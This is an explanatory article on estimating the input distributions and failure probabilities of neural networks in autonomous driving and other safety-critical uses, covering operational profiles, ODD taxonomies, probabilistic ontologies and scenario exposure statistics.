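# Estimating the operational input distribution of neural networks that read images and sensor data

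## What is an operational input distribution, and why estimate it?

The operational input distribution of a neural network is the probability distribution of the raw inputs that the network will receive in use. For a pedestrian detector behind a car's windscreen, each raw input is a camera frame. A colour frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels holds about 6.2 million numbers, and the distribution assigns a probability to every set of such frames. For lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, the raw input is a cloud of points, and for a medical scanner it is a slice or volume of intensities. Nobody can derive such a distribution from first principles, because it depends on roads, weather, patients, lenses and operators' habits.

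Engineers want to know the operational input distribution because a network's overall failure rate depends on it. For example, if a detector misses more people on wet nights than on clear afternoons, its overall miss rate depends on how often it operates on wet nights. Any claim that a network errs on fewer than one input in ten thousand therefore assumes some input distribution, whether or not the person making the claim states it.

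### Musa's operational profile

The idea is older than deep learning. John Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs, developed it with colleagues in a 1987 book on software reliability and described further uses in a 1993 article, according to Musa (1996), *The Operational Profile*. Musa and Ackerman (1989) explained in *Quantifying Software Validation* that any nontrivial program has many orders of magnitude more possible input combinations than anyone can test, and that a single bit out of thousands may separate a combination that runs correctly from one that fails. They proposed treating the inputs as random selections, some more frequent than others, and called the inputs together with their relative frequencies the operational profile. A tester who picks test cases in proportion to those frequencies can state a failure rate with a confidence level without exploring the whole input space.

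In practice the profile was a fairly short list. Musa's example in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* is a call-forwarding service whose operations include entering a phone number and processing a fax call. Fax calls received 17% of the 500 test cases, or 85. Musa's procedure was cruder within an operation, where the tester chose with equal probability among the remaining possibilities, such as a local or non-local forwarding number.

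An operational profile in this sense is a finite list of conditions or classes of input, each with its probability in use. It is a coarse version of the operational input distribution, which matters little if the program handles all members of a class in much the same way. That assumption is less safe for neural networks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) contrasts a calculator that ignores spaces, and so returns the same answer with or without them, with an image classifier that may label two nearly identical pictures differently. An entry such as "rain at night, 10%" doesn't specify which rainy-night images arrive or how often each kind does, and the network's errors may depend on those details.

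### Failure probability as an integral

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, carried Musa's notion over to classifiers with a quantity they call the probability of misclassification per input, or pmi. It is the chance that the network misclassifies the next input drawn from the operational input distribution:

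$$\lambda = \int_{\mathcal X} I(x)\, p(x)\, dx$$

Here $\mathcal X$ is the space of all possible inputs, $I(x)$ equals 1 if the network misclassifies $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $p(x)$ is the operational density, discussed below. The integral adds up the probability of all the inputs that the network misclassifies. Errors over an enormous region of pixel space, such as images of pure static, add almost nothing to the total if no camera in service produces such images, while errors in a tiny region can dominate it if many real images fall there. The network and the true labels determine $I$, and where and how the network is used determines $p$, so moving the camera to another city can change the pmi even if the network stays the same.

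Ordinary test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of $1-\lambda$ if the test inputs are random draws from $p$. If they come from some other density $q$, the fraction of errors approaches the integral of $I(x)q(x)$ instead of $\lambda$ as the test set grows. Zhao and colleagues explicitly assume random sampling from operational use, but concede that this assumption may not hold, because people usually balance training data across categories so that the network will do well on all of them. A test set split off from such data has the same artificial balance.

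In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) shows how large the effect can be with a hypothetical classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A customer in Germany asks two testers whether the classifier reaches the promised 90% accuracy, and each tester selects 1,000 images. Wiesbrock puts the real ratio of dogs to cats in Germany at roughly 3 to 4.

| Source of the 1,000 images | Dogs | Cats | Expected accuracy | Expected error rate |
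|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% | 6% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% | 14% |
| Random photographs in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% | 9.3% |

The classifier is the same in every row. One tester would pass it comfortably and the other would reject it, though both measured it correctly on the images they had.

Wiesbrock distinguishes a complete test set, which contains every relevant class, from a representative one, in which the classes appear in the proportions of actual use. Both testers' sets were complete, but neither was representative. Either tester could still have reached 90.7% by computing the accuracy on dogs and on cats separately and weighting the two by 3/7 and 4/7. The first tester had only 100 dogs, however, so the corrected figure would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 random photographs. Weighting also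 corrects only for differences that the tester has identified. If both testers photographed pets indoors and the customers photograph them in the street, weighting by species does not correct for that difference.

### Density, likelihood and the models that supply them

The $p(x)$ in the integral is a density, or probability per unit of volume. For continuous inputs any single point has probability zero, so Zhao and colleagues are speaking loosely when they describe $p(x)$ as the probability that $x$ is the next input. A density can also exceed 1. For example, a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval. To get a probability, one integrates the density over a region or, if the region is small, multiplies the density by the region's volume. Zhao and colleagues do the latter for points in a unit square, multiplying the density at the centre of a cell of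 side 0.004 by the cell's area, 0.000016. Their reliability estimates are built from such cells.

Strictly speaking, stored images are discrete, so each one has its own probability. This is of limited help because there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels per value.

Densities also depend on the units. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 numbers. If an engineer rescales them from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1, the volume of every region shrinks by a factor of $255^{3072}$, and the natural logarithm of the density rises by about 17,000, although the images are the same. One therefore cannot tell how often something happens from a density value alone.

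The likelihood of an input is the density that a fitted model assigns to it. Researchers nearly always report its logarithm, because the likelihood of a whole dataset is a product over its members that a computer cannot store. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Fitting usually means adjusting the model to make the average log-likelihood of the training data as high as possible. If one image has a log-likelihood 10 higher than another, the model assigns it a density about 22,000 times greater. How often similar images turn up also depends on the volume they occupy, so images like the first are not necessarily 22,000 times as common as images like the second.

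A standard way to estimate a density without assuming its shape is kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a small smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps. For $n$ data points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in $d$ dimensions,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-x_j}{h}\right)$$

where $K$ is the shape of the bump, often a Gaussian, and $h$ is the bandwidth, which sets its width. (Zhao and colleagues print the one-dimensional divisor $nh$. For their two-dimensional points it should be $nh^2$, or the total probability does not come to 1.) The choice of $h$ matters more than the choice of $K$. When $h$ is too small the estimate is a spike at each data point with almost nothing between, so that a new and perfectly ordinary input looks impossible. When it is too large, probability leaks from the common inputs into regions where none occur. Zhao and colleagues chose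 $h = 0.2$ by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the data and keeping the bandwidth that gives the remaining part the highest likelihood.

For images, most recent work uses deep generative models, neural networks that learn to represent the distribution of their data. A normalizing flow is the kind with the most direct claim to be a density estimate. It consists of an invertible function $f$ that carries an image $x$ to a point $z = f(x)$ of simple random noise, for which the density $p_Z$ is known, usually a Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image exactly:

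$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for stretching. Suppose $x$ is a single number and $x = 3z$, so $f(x) = x/3$. The same probability now covers three times the length, so the density falls to a third of its value, and $1/3$ is the derivative of $f$. In many dimensions, the determinant replaces that derivative and gives the factor by which $f$ expands or shrinks a small volume around $x$. Because $f$ is invertible, $z$ must have as many dimensions as $x$, so a flow for 3,072-number images works in 3,072 dimensions throughout.

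A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a short code in a lower-dimensional latent space and learns to rebuild the image from that code. It gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, not the exact value. An autoregressive model puts the numbers in an image in a fixed order and predicts each from those before it. The product of these predictions is an exact likelihood, but generation is slow because the model produces one number at a time. A diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into an image by removing the noise in many small steps. It produces very good samples, but getting a likelihood from it requires either using a bound or doing considerable extra computation.

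### What an assessor may want to know

Some reliability arguments do not need a probability density. The minimum an assessor may ask for is a description of the set of possible inputs. In automated driving this is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work, such as road types, weather and speeds. An assessor with a good list can claim to have tested every condition on it and can report the worst result, but cannot calculate a failure probability from the list alone. In the dogs-and-cats case, someone who knows only that both species occur can conclude only that the error rate is between 5% and 15%. For autonomous vehicles, Zhao therefore asks for probabilities over the conditions in the ODD and does not accept a list of possible scenarios as a substitute.

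An operational profile gives the frequency of each operating condition, so a network's results in each condition can be averaged using those frequencies as weights. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) did this for an object detector in *CUBICS*. They sorted the 10,000 validation images of BDD100K, a public collection of driving images, into situations by weather and time of day, and measured recall, the share of the people present that the detector finds. Recall was 0.65 in clear daytime and 0.58 on rainy nights. For fog at dawn or dusk they estimated 0.25, but from only 22 people, of whom the detector found 5. Overall recall was 0.653 with or without weighting by situation, because the weights came from the same images as the results. For a fleet that met half its pedestrians in clear daytime and half on rainy nights, recall would be nearer 0.62. Claiming that figure for a real fleet would require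 measuring the fleet's own mix of conditions, and the rainy nights in the dataset would have to resemble the fleet's.

A full density over raw inputs would remove the second proviso, because it covers variation within conditions as well as between them. An assessor could use it to compute the probability of any region of input space, including regions outside any listed condition, and combine that probability with the network's error rate there. The accuracy of the resulting claim would depend on the density estimate, which is by far the hardest of the three to obtain.

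One can estimate the pmi without knowing the density $p(x)$. Zhao describes the simple case, which is to draw inputs at random from actual use, run the system on them, count the failures and put a binomial confidence interval around the proportion. The standard error is $\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)/n}$, which does not depend on the dimension of the input. A thousand random frames are enough to estimate an error rate of 10% to within about one percentage point, whether a frame holds 3,000 numbers or six million.

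The draws must be independent and the pattern of use stable, and sensor data make both requirements hard to meet. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count one input per decision of a car's safety monitor rather than one per camera or lidar sample. Even so, they consider independence an approximation at best. In their invented example log, six consecutive decisions concern a single approach to one object, as the gap closes from 24.6 to 20.9 metres, so they carry much less information than six separate encounters would.

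Sampling from use also requires many labelled inputs when failures are rare. If $n$ independent inputs produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the pmi is about $3/n$, so supporting a claim of one error in a million takes about three million correctly labelled inputs on which the network makes no errors. The sample is available only after the system, or a similar one, has collected data in the field, and a new site may require a new sample.

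The main practical reason to estimate the distribution is that it would let an assessor use tests that did not come from random sampling, including tests aimed at difficult inputs. Zhao describes the standard method, importance sampling, in which the assessor tests failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then weights the results to correct for this. The weight of an input is its density in use divided by its density in the test. These weights are easy to calculate with two species, where each of the first tester's dogs has a weight of 4.3 and each cat a weight of 0.63. With raw images, each weight is a ratio of two densities over thousands or millions of dimensions, and any error in the ratio directly affects the estimated failure probability.

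## Can a list of operating conditions stand in for the distribution?

Developers of automated vehicles usually begin with a list of the conditions under which the vehicle may drive itself, rather than a density over camera frames, because someone has to decide those conditions anyway. If the list could replace the distribution, most of the difficulty of estimating the distribution would disappear.

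### How an operational design domain is written

The usual definition of an ODD comes from standard J3016, published by the engineering society SAE International. It mentions limits on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

That leaves every developer free to choose different headings, so standards bodies have written taxonomies, which are hierarchical lists of attributes to fill in. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), for developers and organisations preparing safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), drew on PAS 1883 and also sets a format for writing an ODD down. BSI withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025 and replaced it with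 *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025), which gives guidance on using the ISO standard. According to the scope note in the British edition of ISO 34503, *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the standard is mainly for level 3 and level 4 systems, which drive themselves only under stated conditions. A level 5 system could drive anywhere, so its ODD has no limits.

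Both taxonomies have three main branches: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. A short specification for an imaginary taxi service might look like this:

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | City streets and main roads in a mapped area |
| Scenery | Junctions | Any except railway crossings |
| Environment | Light | Day or night |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 7 mm per hour |
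| Environment | Snow and ice | None |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 150 m |
| Dynamic elements | Vehicle speed | Up to 70 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians |

With a list like this, the vehicle can pull over when the rain gets too heavy, and a tester can see that nobody has yet tried the system at night. In the integral for the pmi, however, the list only shows the region where the density $p(x)$ may be above zero. It doesn't show how $p(x)$ varies inside that region.

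### Two fleets with the same ODD

Suppose two fleets use this specification and the same pedestrian detector. On main roads the detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians on dry days, 1% on dry nights, 1% on wet days and 4% on wet nights. In city streets, where parked cars hide people, each rate doubles. The shares below are of all pedestrians each fleet meets. For now, light, rain and road type vary independently.

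| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 10% | 70% |
| Rain | 10% | 30% |
| City streets | 20% | 90% |
| Overall miss rate | 0.75% | 2.9% |

Both fleets stay within the ODD all the time, and fleet B misses nearly four times as large a share of pedestrians.

Even these percentages don't determine the overall miss rate. If 70% of fleet B's encounters happen at night and 30% happen in rain, wet nights could account for anywhere from 0 to 30% of encounters. The overall miss rate is 1.9% if it never rains at night and 3.3% if it rains only at night. The earlier figure of 2.9% assumed that night and rain are independent, which puts wet nights at 21%.

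A complete table of joint frequencies would settle that, but would still not describe the images within each entry. Writing $P(c)$ for the probability of condition $c$ and $\lambda_c$ for the failure rate in that condition,

$$\lambda = \sum_c P(c)\,\lambda_c .$$

Each $\lambda_c$ is an average over frames in condition $c$, so an assessor who measures the wet-night value on an unrepresentative mix of wet-night frames will get the wrong total even if every $P(c)$ is exact.

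### Adding probabilities to an ontology

Wiesbrock's September 2026 report is the most detailed recent attempt to supply the missing frequencies. It starts from an ontology, a formal catalogue of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. The modeller divides each property into a finite number of classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Every situation in the ODD then belongs to exactly one combination of classes. A probabilistically extended ontology (PEON) adds a probability for each combination.

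Under Wiesbrock's uniformity hypothesis, the modeller should keep dividing the operating conditions into finer classes until the network probably fails equally often on all samples from the same class. If that held, it would not matter which images within a class the network received. But Wiesbrock concedes that modellers with realistic resources can hardly define such a division systematically. The number of combinations also grows quickly. In one example, four positions of the sun, five temperature classes, four wind classes and seven times of day already give 560 combinations, without including railway signals.

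Nobody could fill in and maintain that many probabilities by hand, so the modeller supplies much less and algorithms compute the rest.

First, each property needs a marginal distribution, which gives the probabilities of its values regardless of the other properties. In the weather example, each season has probability 0.25, and temperature has probabilities of 0.05 for very cold, 0.15 for cold, 0.4 for chilly, 0.3 for warm and 0.1 for hot. For wind speed, the user only has to specify a Weibull distribution and its parameters. The software calculates the probability of strong wind by integrating the curve over the speeds that count as strong, and recalculates it if someone changes that range.

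The modeller then specifies how the properties depend on one another. Some dependencies are logical, such as the absence of snow in warm weather. Others are rough functional relationships, such as temperature rising towards midday and then falling. Where the dependencies form a loop, the modeller adds a common cause, such as the time of day, to obtain a graph without loops.

The mathematical task is to combine marginals and dependencies into a joint distribution. A joint distribution that reproduces two given marginals is called a coupling. If the two properties have $n$ and $m$ classes, fixing the marginals leaves $(n-1)(m-1)$ numbers free, so there are usually infinitely many couplings. A logical rule may determine these numbers. If snow falls 5% of the time, and only during the 20% of the time that is cold or very cold, then the probability of snow in cold or very cold weather must be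 25%.

For functional relationships Wiesbrock uses optimal transport, which the report explains through bakeries and bread shops. Every bakery has a fixed output and every shop fixed sales, and the problem is to find the cheapest delivery plan that uses all the bread. Here the bakeries are times of day, the shops are temperatures, and a delivery is expensive if it pairs a time with a temperature far from the expected one. With $F(i)$ for the temperature class expected at time $i$, the algorithm chooses the coupling $p(i,j)$ that minimises

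$$\sum_{i,j} \mathrm{dist}\big(F(i),\,j\big)\; p(i,j).$$

The solution follows the assumed curve as closely as the marginals permit, which is usually too closely. If a modeller told the program that rain goes with night, it would put 30% of fleet B's encounters on wet nights, the most the marginals allow. Wiesbrock therefore adds noise. The algorithm starts from weights $\exp(-\beta(i-j)^2)$, which favour pairs of classes with similar rank, and rescales rows and columns until the marginals are right again. A large $\beta$ gives a tight relationship and $\beta=0$ gives independence. In the fleet example, changing $\beta$ would move the miss rate between 2.9% and 3.3%. The marginals contain no information about $\beta$, so it has to come from records of both properties together. Wiesbrock suggests choosing the value that reproduces the correlation in those records.

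Finally, the program sorts the properties so that each comes after those it depends on, and turns the couplings into conditional probabilities. The result is a Bayesian network, a graph that a computer can use to sample complete situations one property at a time. When temperature and wind both depend on the time of day, the joint distribution is the product of the two couplings divided by the probability of the time. This makes temperature and wind independent at any given hour, so a modeller who thinks hot afternoons are calmer than cool ones has to add that link separately.

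In the railway example, the network first draws a category of line, with probability 0.1 for urban and 0.4 for freight. It then draws the number of track sections, from three to seven with equal probability, and gives each section a length class, a curvature class and a direction. Shape depends on category, so high-speed lines are long and nearly straight. The program draws exact lengths and radii uniformly from each class's range, joins the sections with smooth curves, and adds signals, crossing roads, a station, a wood and weather. In an exploratory project called AI-LOK, Wiesbrock and colleagues rendered such situations in simulators to test an obstacle detector for trains.

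### When to stop testing, and what the result refers to

Once test cases are random draws from the PEON, ordinary statistics determine how many are needed. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure probability and suppose that the true one, $p$, is about half of that. The tester wants to reject a good system with probability at most $\alpha$ and to accept a bad one with probability at most $\beta'$. When $p_0$ is small, the formula that Wiesbrock gives for this comes to roughly

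$$n \approx \frac{4}{p_0}\left(\frac{z_{\alpha}}{\sqrt{2}} + z_{\beta'}\right)^2$$

cases, where $z_{\alpha}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$, and likewise for $z_{\beta'}$. With both risks at 5%, a limit of one failure in a thousand requires about 31,500 cases. A limit of one in a million, which Wiesbrock mentions for detecting people on the track, requires about 32 million.

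The same model can also give a distribution for part of the ODD, which is sometimes necessary. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in fifty million. With equal numbers of each, the average miss rate is about one in a hundred million, which meets the target. Testing each group separately would show that the detector doesn't meet the target for dark-skinned people.

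The formula for $n$ accounts only for random sampling error. If the assessor of fleet B sampled from fleet A's mix, the estimate would settle near 0.75%, and further tests would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. The result therefore depends on where the probabilities come from, and this is the weakest part of the report. Wiesbrock refers the modeller to websites, meteorological tables, the Federal Statistical Office and railway institutes, and recommends general statistical theory where no data exist. The report describes the weather figures above as examples only. Its railway model uses uniform distributions for the number of track sections, the positions of signals and the movements of vehicles, mostly for simplicity.

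Official statistics may also describe the wrong population. The share of hours with rain in Germany is not the share of a taxi's pedestrian encounters that happen in rain, because people walk less and take more taxis when it is wet. (Measured weather frequencies are a subject of their own.)

Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of the population is better than none, and cites earlier experiments in which rough statistical models did better than selecting combinations systematically. That seems right for choosing tests but less convincing for a numerical reliability claim, where a precise figure for the wrong mix may be more misleading than no figure. Using the approximation as a contract is more defensible. If customer and supplier agree on a PEON beforehand, both know what "90% accuracy" refers to, and the customer can later check the agreed frequencies against experience. Wiesbrock leaves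 an in-depth trial on a concrete AI system to future work.

### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

A proposal from January 2026 reverses the procedure. Christensen, Hoemann and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recorded operating states and compute the boundary of the ODD from them. They place a smooth bump of height 1 on every recorded state and combine the bumps into an affinity,

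$$\alpha(x) = 1-\prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big),$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the height at $x$ of the bump on record $i$. The affinity is close to 1 near the data and falls towards 0 away from them. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps, which fill the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. If the developer also has examples of forbidden states, the algorithm shrinks the nearby bumps until the affinity there is below a set limit.

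This method resembles kernel density estimation but serves a different purpose. Christensen and colleagues delete repeated records before placing the kernels, so a state that an aircraft visited ten thousand times counts as much as one it visited once. The resulting affinity doesn't integrate to 1 and is not a density.

How often states occur matters only when the developer chooses the affinity threshold above which a state belongs to the ODD. To choose it, the developer sets aside some records, keeping repeats, and ranks them by affinity. With 999 such records and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is the hundredth lowest score. A future record then has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the ODD, provided it comes from the same source as the records set aside. Lowering the tolerance to one in ten thousand would take at least 9,999 records.

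In the October 2026 version, the tests began with artificial regions whose boundaries were known. With 1,000 points in two dimensions, the method scored between 0.970 and 0.992 out of a perfect 1, slightly below ordinary kernel density estimation on all four shapes. In five dimensions it scored 0.856 and, at a fixed threshold of 0.5, wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the region. Calibrated thresholds worked much better, excluding at least 93% of outside points in separate runs, but the method had these difficulties with far fewer dimensions than the millions in a camera frame.

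The realistic test covered aircraft collision avoidance, where a few numbers, such as relative altitude and time to closest approach, describe each state. The method used 622,110 recorded states for vertical avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal, and the regions it produced lay almost entirely inside the known ODDs. However, with the 10% tolerance, it rejected 41% of the permitted vertical test points and 54% of the horizontal ones, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

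The method did better at finding holes. Christensen and colleagues removed a dangerous region from the vertical data, where aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and within eight seconds of closest approach. The convex hull, the smallest region without dents that encloses all the data, wrongly included 55% of test points from the hole. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% after the algorithm received the forbidden points. A specification that sets a separate range for each attribute has the same weakness as the hull, because it allows every combination of values within those ranges.

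### Why the distribution needs a validated ODD

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, considers a neural network that looks for "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. Pai defines the network's failure probability as a sum over inputs, as in the pmi, and calls careful characterisation of the input distribution a key requirement when defining the ODD. Pai argues that a performance requirement refers to a distribution, that engineers can estimate performance only from data representing that distribution, and that they need a well-defined and validated ODD from which to sample those data. Pai also attributes failures on slightly disturbed inputs to an inadequate definition of the ODD and the distribution, which implies that both should include unusual inputs.

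Verifying the system's miss rate depends heavily on how the test data are sampled. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines twelve images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them. Treating the images as independent, Pai calculates that the miss rate per image can be at most 10%, and that the test set needs at least 26,393 independent samples drawn from a representative distribution.

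Conditions that persist through all twelve images invalidate this calculation. Suppose that 5% of taxi operations take place in fog, where the network misses 60% of images, and that it misses 7.4% otherwise. The average is still 10%, so the network passes. But in fog the system fails to confirm the sign about two times in three, which makes the overall failure rate about 3.3%, more than 160 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but replies that the assumption serves only to set requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated sequences. That is fair, but fog must be as frequent in those sequences as it is at the airport. A validated ODD would establish that fog is permitted, but the 5% figure would have to come from another source.

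### Experts or data

The strongest reason to have experts write the conditions is that they can supply what the recordings lack. An expert can include a valid condition that no vehicle has yet met, and can exclude one that is common but dangerous. Christensen and colleagues point out that their own method does neither by itself. It keeps unsafe states from the recordings inside the ODD and leaves valid states missing from the recordings outside. They have not tested it on operation that differs from the recordings, and they present it as support for expert practice. Experts can also write their list before the system exists, and a passenger or regulator can read it.

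Christensen and colleagues argue, however, that experts' descriptions of complex environments are often incomplete. Experts are also poor at estimating how often conditions occur together, and they tend to name conditions that matter to human drivers. A network may be more sensitive to the camera's exposure setting than to whether the road is a main road. Analysts can fairly easily correct the frequencies with data, but they can find a missing attribute only if someone recorded it or if they examine the network's errors.

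The two approaches can be combined. Experts can choose the attributes and the absolute exclusions, and fleet logs can supply the marginals and correlations, which Wiesbrock also proposes to check against samples. An assessor still has to estimate the failure rate within each condition from images that represent that fleet's use. The list is most useful for importance sampling, where an assessor can collect extra wet-night frames and weight the results by the measured frequency of wet nights.

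## How are the frequencies of driving scenarios estimated?

Researchers in automated driving usually estimate the frequencies from recordings of traffic. They divide the recordings into scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic with a type, such as a cut-in, and a few numerical parameters. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the car under test, and the parameters might be the two vehicles' speeds and the gap between them. The exposure of a scenario is how often it occurs in use, and it can be estimated for a whole type or for particular parameter values. A density over three or four numbers is much easier to estimate than one over camera frames, so researchers have been able to use these estimates to calculate a failure probability.

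### From recordings to a risk per hour

Much of the published work comes from Erwin de Gelder and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) gives the full calculation and applies it to adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Twenty experienced drivers each drove a 50 km route six times in a car with three radars and a camera, which produced 63 hours of data.

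Software tags what each vehicle is doing at each moment, for example "changing lane" or "braking", and then searches for combinations of tags. In a cut-in, a vehicle changes lane and becomes the leading vehicle while doing so. The search found 1,300 cases of a leading vehicle slowing down, 297 cut-ins and 291 approaches to a slower vehicle. Dividing these counts by 63 hours gives exposures of 20.6, 4.71 and 4.62 per hour.

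Analysts often assume that scenarios such as cut-ins follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant rate. The hourly counts in *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) contradicted this assumption for all three scenario types studied. The rate probably varies with the road, the driver and the time of day, which makes the estimated rate less certain than the Poisson formula implies. The paper used the variation between hours to estimate a standard error of 0.52 per hour for the cut-in rate, whereas the Poisson formula, $\sqrt{N}/n$ for $N$ events in $n$ hours, would give 0.27.

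The next step is to estimate a joint density for the parameters. For cut-ins, de Gelder and colleagues used the gap and the initial speeds of both vehicles. They scaled these to equal spread and fitted a kernel density estimate $\hat f$, choosing the bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation. To draw a new scenario from $\hat f$, one picks a recorded scenario at random and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the bandwidth.

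A simulator then runs the system in each generated scenario. If $R(x)=1$ when the scenario with parameters $x$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the crash probability per scenario is

$$\mu = \int R(x)\,\hat f(x)\,dx \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{MC}}}\sum_{k=1}^{N_{\mathrm{MC}}} R(x_k), \qquad x_k \sim \hat f .$$

This is the integral for the pmi with scenario parameters in place of raw inputs and crashes in place of misclassifications. Crashes are rare, so most of the simulations reveal little. After 10,000 runs, de Gelder and colleagues therefore kept the 200 most critical scenarios, those with the shortest time to collision, and fitted a second density $g$ to them. They drew another 10,000 scenarios from $g$ and corrected for the change:

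$$\mu \approx \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{IS}}}\sum_{k=1}^{N_{\mathrm{IS}}} R(x_k)\,\frac{\hat f(x_k)}{g(x_k)}, \qquad x_k \sim g .$$

The importance weights don't correct errors in $\hat f$. If $\hat f$ is ten times too high where the crashes happen, the estimated crash probability is also ten times too high. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review, lists the exposure of each sampled scenario among the requirements for importance sampling, and names databases of real driving as the source of this information.

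Finally, the risk for a scenario type $C$ is its exposure times the probability of an injury:

$$\mathrm{Risk}(C) = \frac{N}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{IS}}}\sum_{k=1}^{N_{\mathrm{IS}}} P(\text{injury}\mid x_k)\,R(x_k)\,\frac{\hat f(x_k)}{g(x_k)} .$$

The injury probability came from a model that other researchers had fitted to 1,406 rear-end crashes. For cut-ins, with a human driver ready to take over, the result was $1.75\times10^{-5}$ moderate or worse injuries per hour, or about one every 57,000 hours. Adding up the rates for the scenario types gives an upper bound on the total, because some events belong to more than one type. De Gelder and colleagues do not determine how many types a full assessment needs, but they suggest starting with an existing catalogue of 67 and expect a complex ODD to require more.

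The estimate of one injury in 57,000 hours refers to a period about 900 times longer than the recordings. It therefore depends on the simulator and the outer parts of $\hat f$ to account for events that the recordings don't contain.

### Rates depend on the rules for counting

Even the count of scenarios depends on the rules used to extract them. In 2022 the same group reported 1,150 braking leaders and 289 cut-ins from recordings that match the earlier ones in their stated details (20 drivers, a set route, 63 hours, three radars and a camera). If the recordings are the same, the exposure to braking leaders drops from 20.6 to 18.3 per hour, or by about two standard errors, presumably because the extraction rules or filters had changed. Any rule-based method involves such choices. For instance, the algorithm in *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (2025) includes a speed drop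 of more than 5 m/s and an interval of more than 6 seconds among its criteria for separating scenarios. Any report of an exposure therefore needs to state the extraction rule, and the simulated scenarios have to follow the same rule.

Larger collections contain more events but do not always give a rate per hour. The highD dataset consists of vehicle tracks from drone video of German motorways at six locations. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the car under test and found 2,992 cut-ins, or one for every 37 vehicles. Converting this to a rate per hour would also require the time each vehicle spent in view, and the rate would apply only to the filmed stretches of motorway.

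Data from automated fleets should be better still because they show how other drivers behave around an automated car, but the amount a study can use may be small. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) draws on 104,000 clips from several American metropolitan areas, released by the driverless taxi operator Waymo. Each clip lasts 9.1 seconds, for a total of about 263 hours. The study kept 25,906 clips from highways and arterial roads in which the car held at least 5 m/s for five seconds. These total about 65 hours, only slightly more than TNO recorded with a single car.

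Dividing the number of cut-ins by those 65 hours would not give the rate at which Waymo's vehicles encounter them, because the speed filter removes stop-and-go traffic and Waymo selected the clips for interesting interactions between road users. A fleet operator could avoid both problems by counting events in its complete logs, which would also show how the rate differs between cities. Statistical methods for this kind of evidence are still new. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that most statistical work on autonomous vehicles concerns miles driven, and lists estimating residual risk from scenarios as an open question.

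### Choosing the parameters

A few parameters cannot reproduce a real manoeuvre exactly. The 2021 calculation assumed that the vehicle cutting in changes lane instantly and then keeps a constant speed. In United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the modelled vehicle moves sideways at a constant speed, but its forward speed is also constant.

To measure the effect of such simplifications, de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated 362 highD cut-ins in which the other vehicle was slower and close. They ran each one with its recorded motion and with several simplified versions, varying the initial time gap in ten steps from 2 seconds down to 0.2. They checked whether the simplified scenario failed when the recorded one did. The choice of parameters changed the results significantly, and the size of the change depended on the scenario type, the driver model and the definition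 of failure. Some simplified versions agreed with the recorded motion better than the regulation's version did. A set of parameters that works for one system may therefore be inadequate for another.

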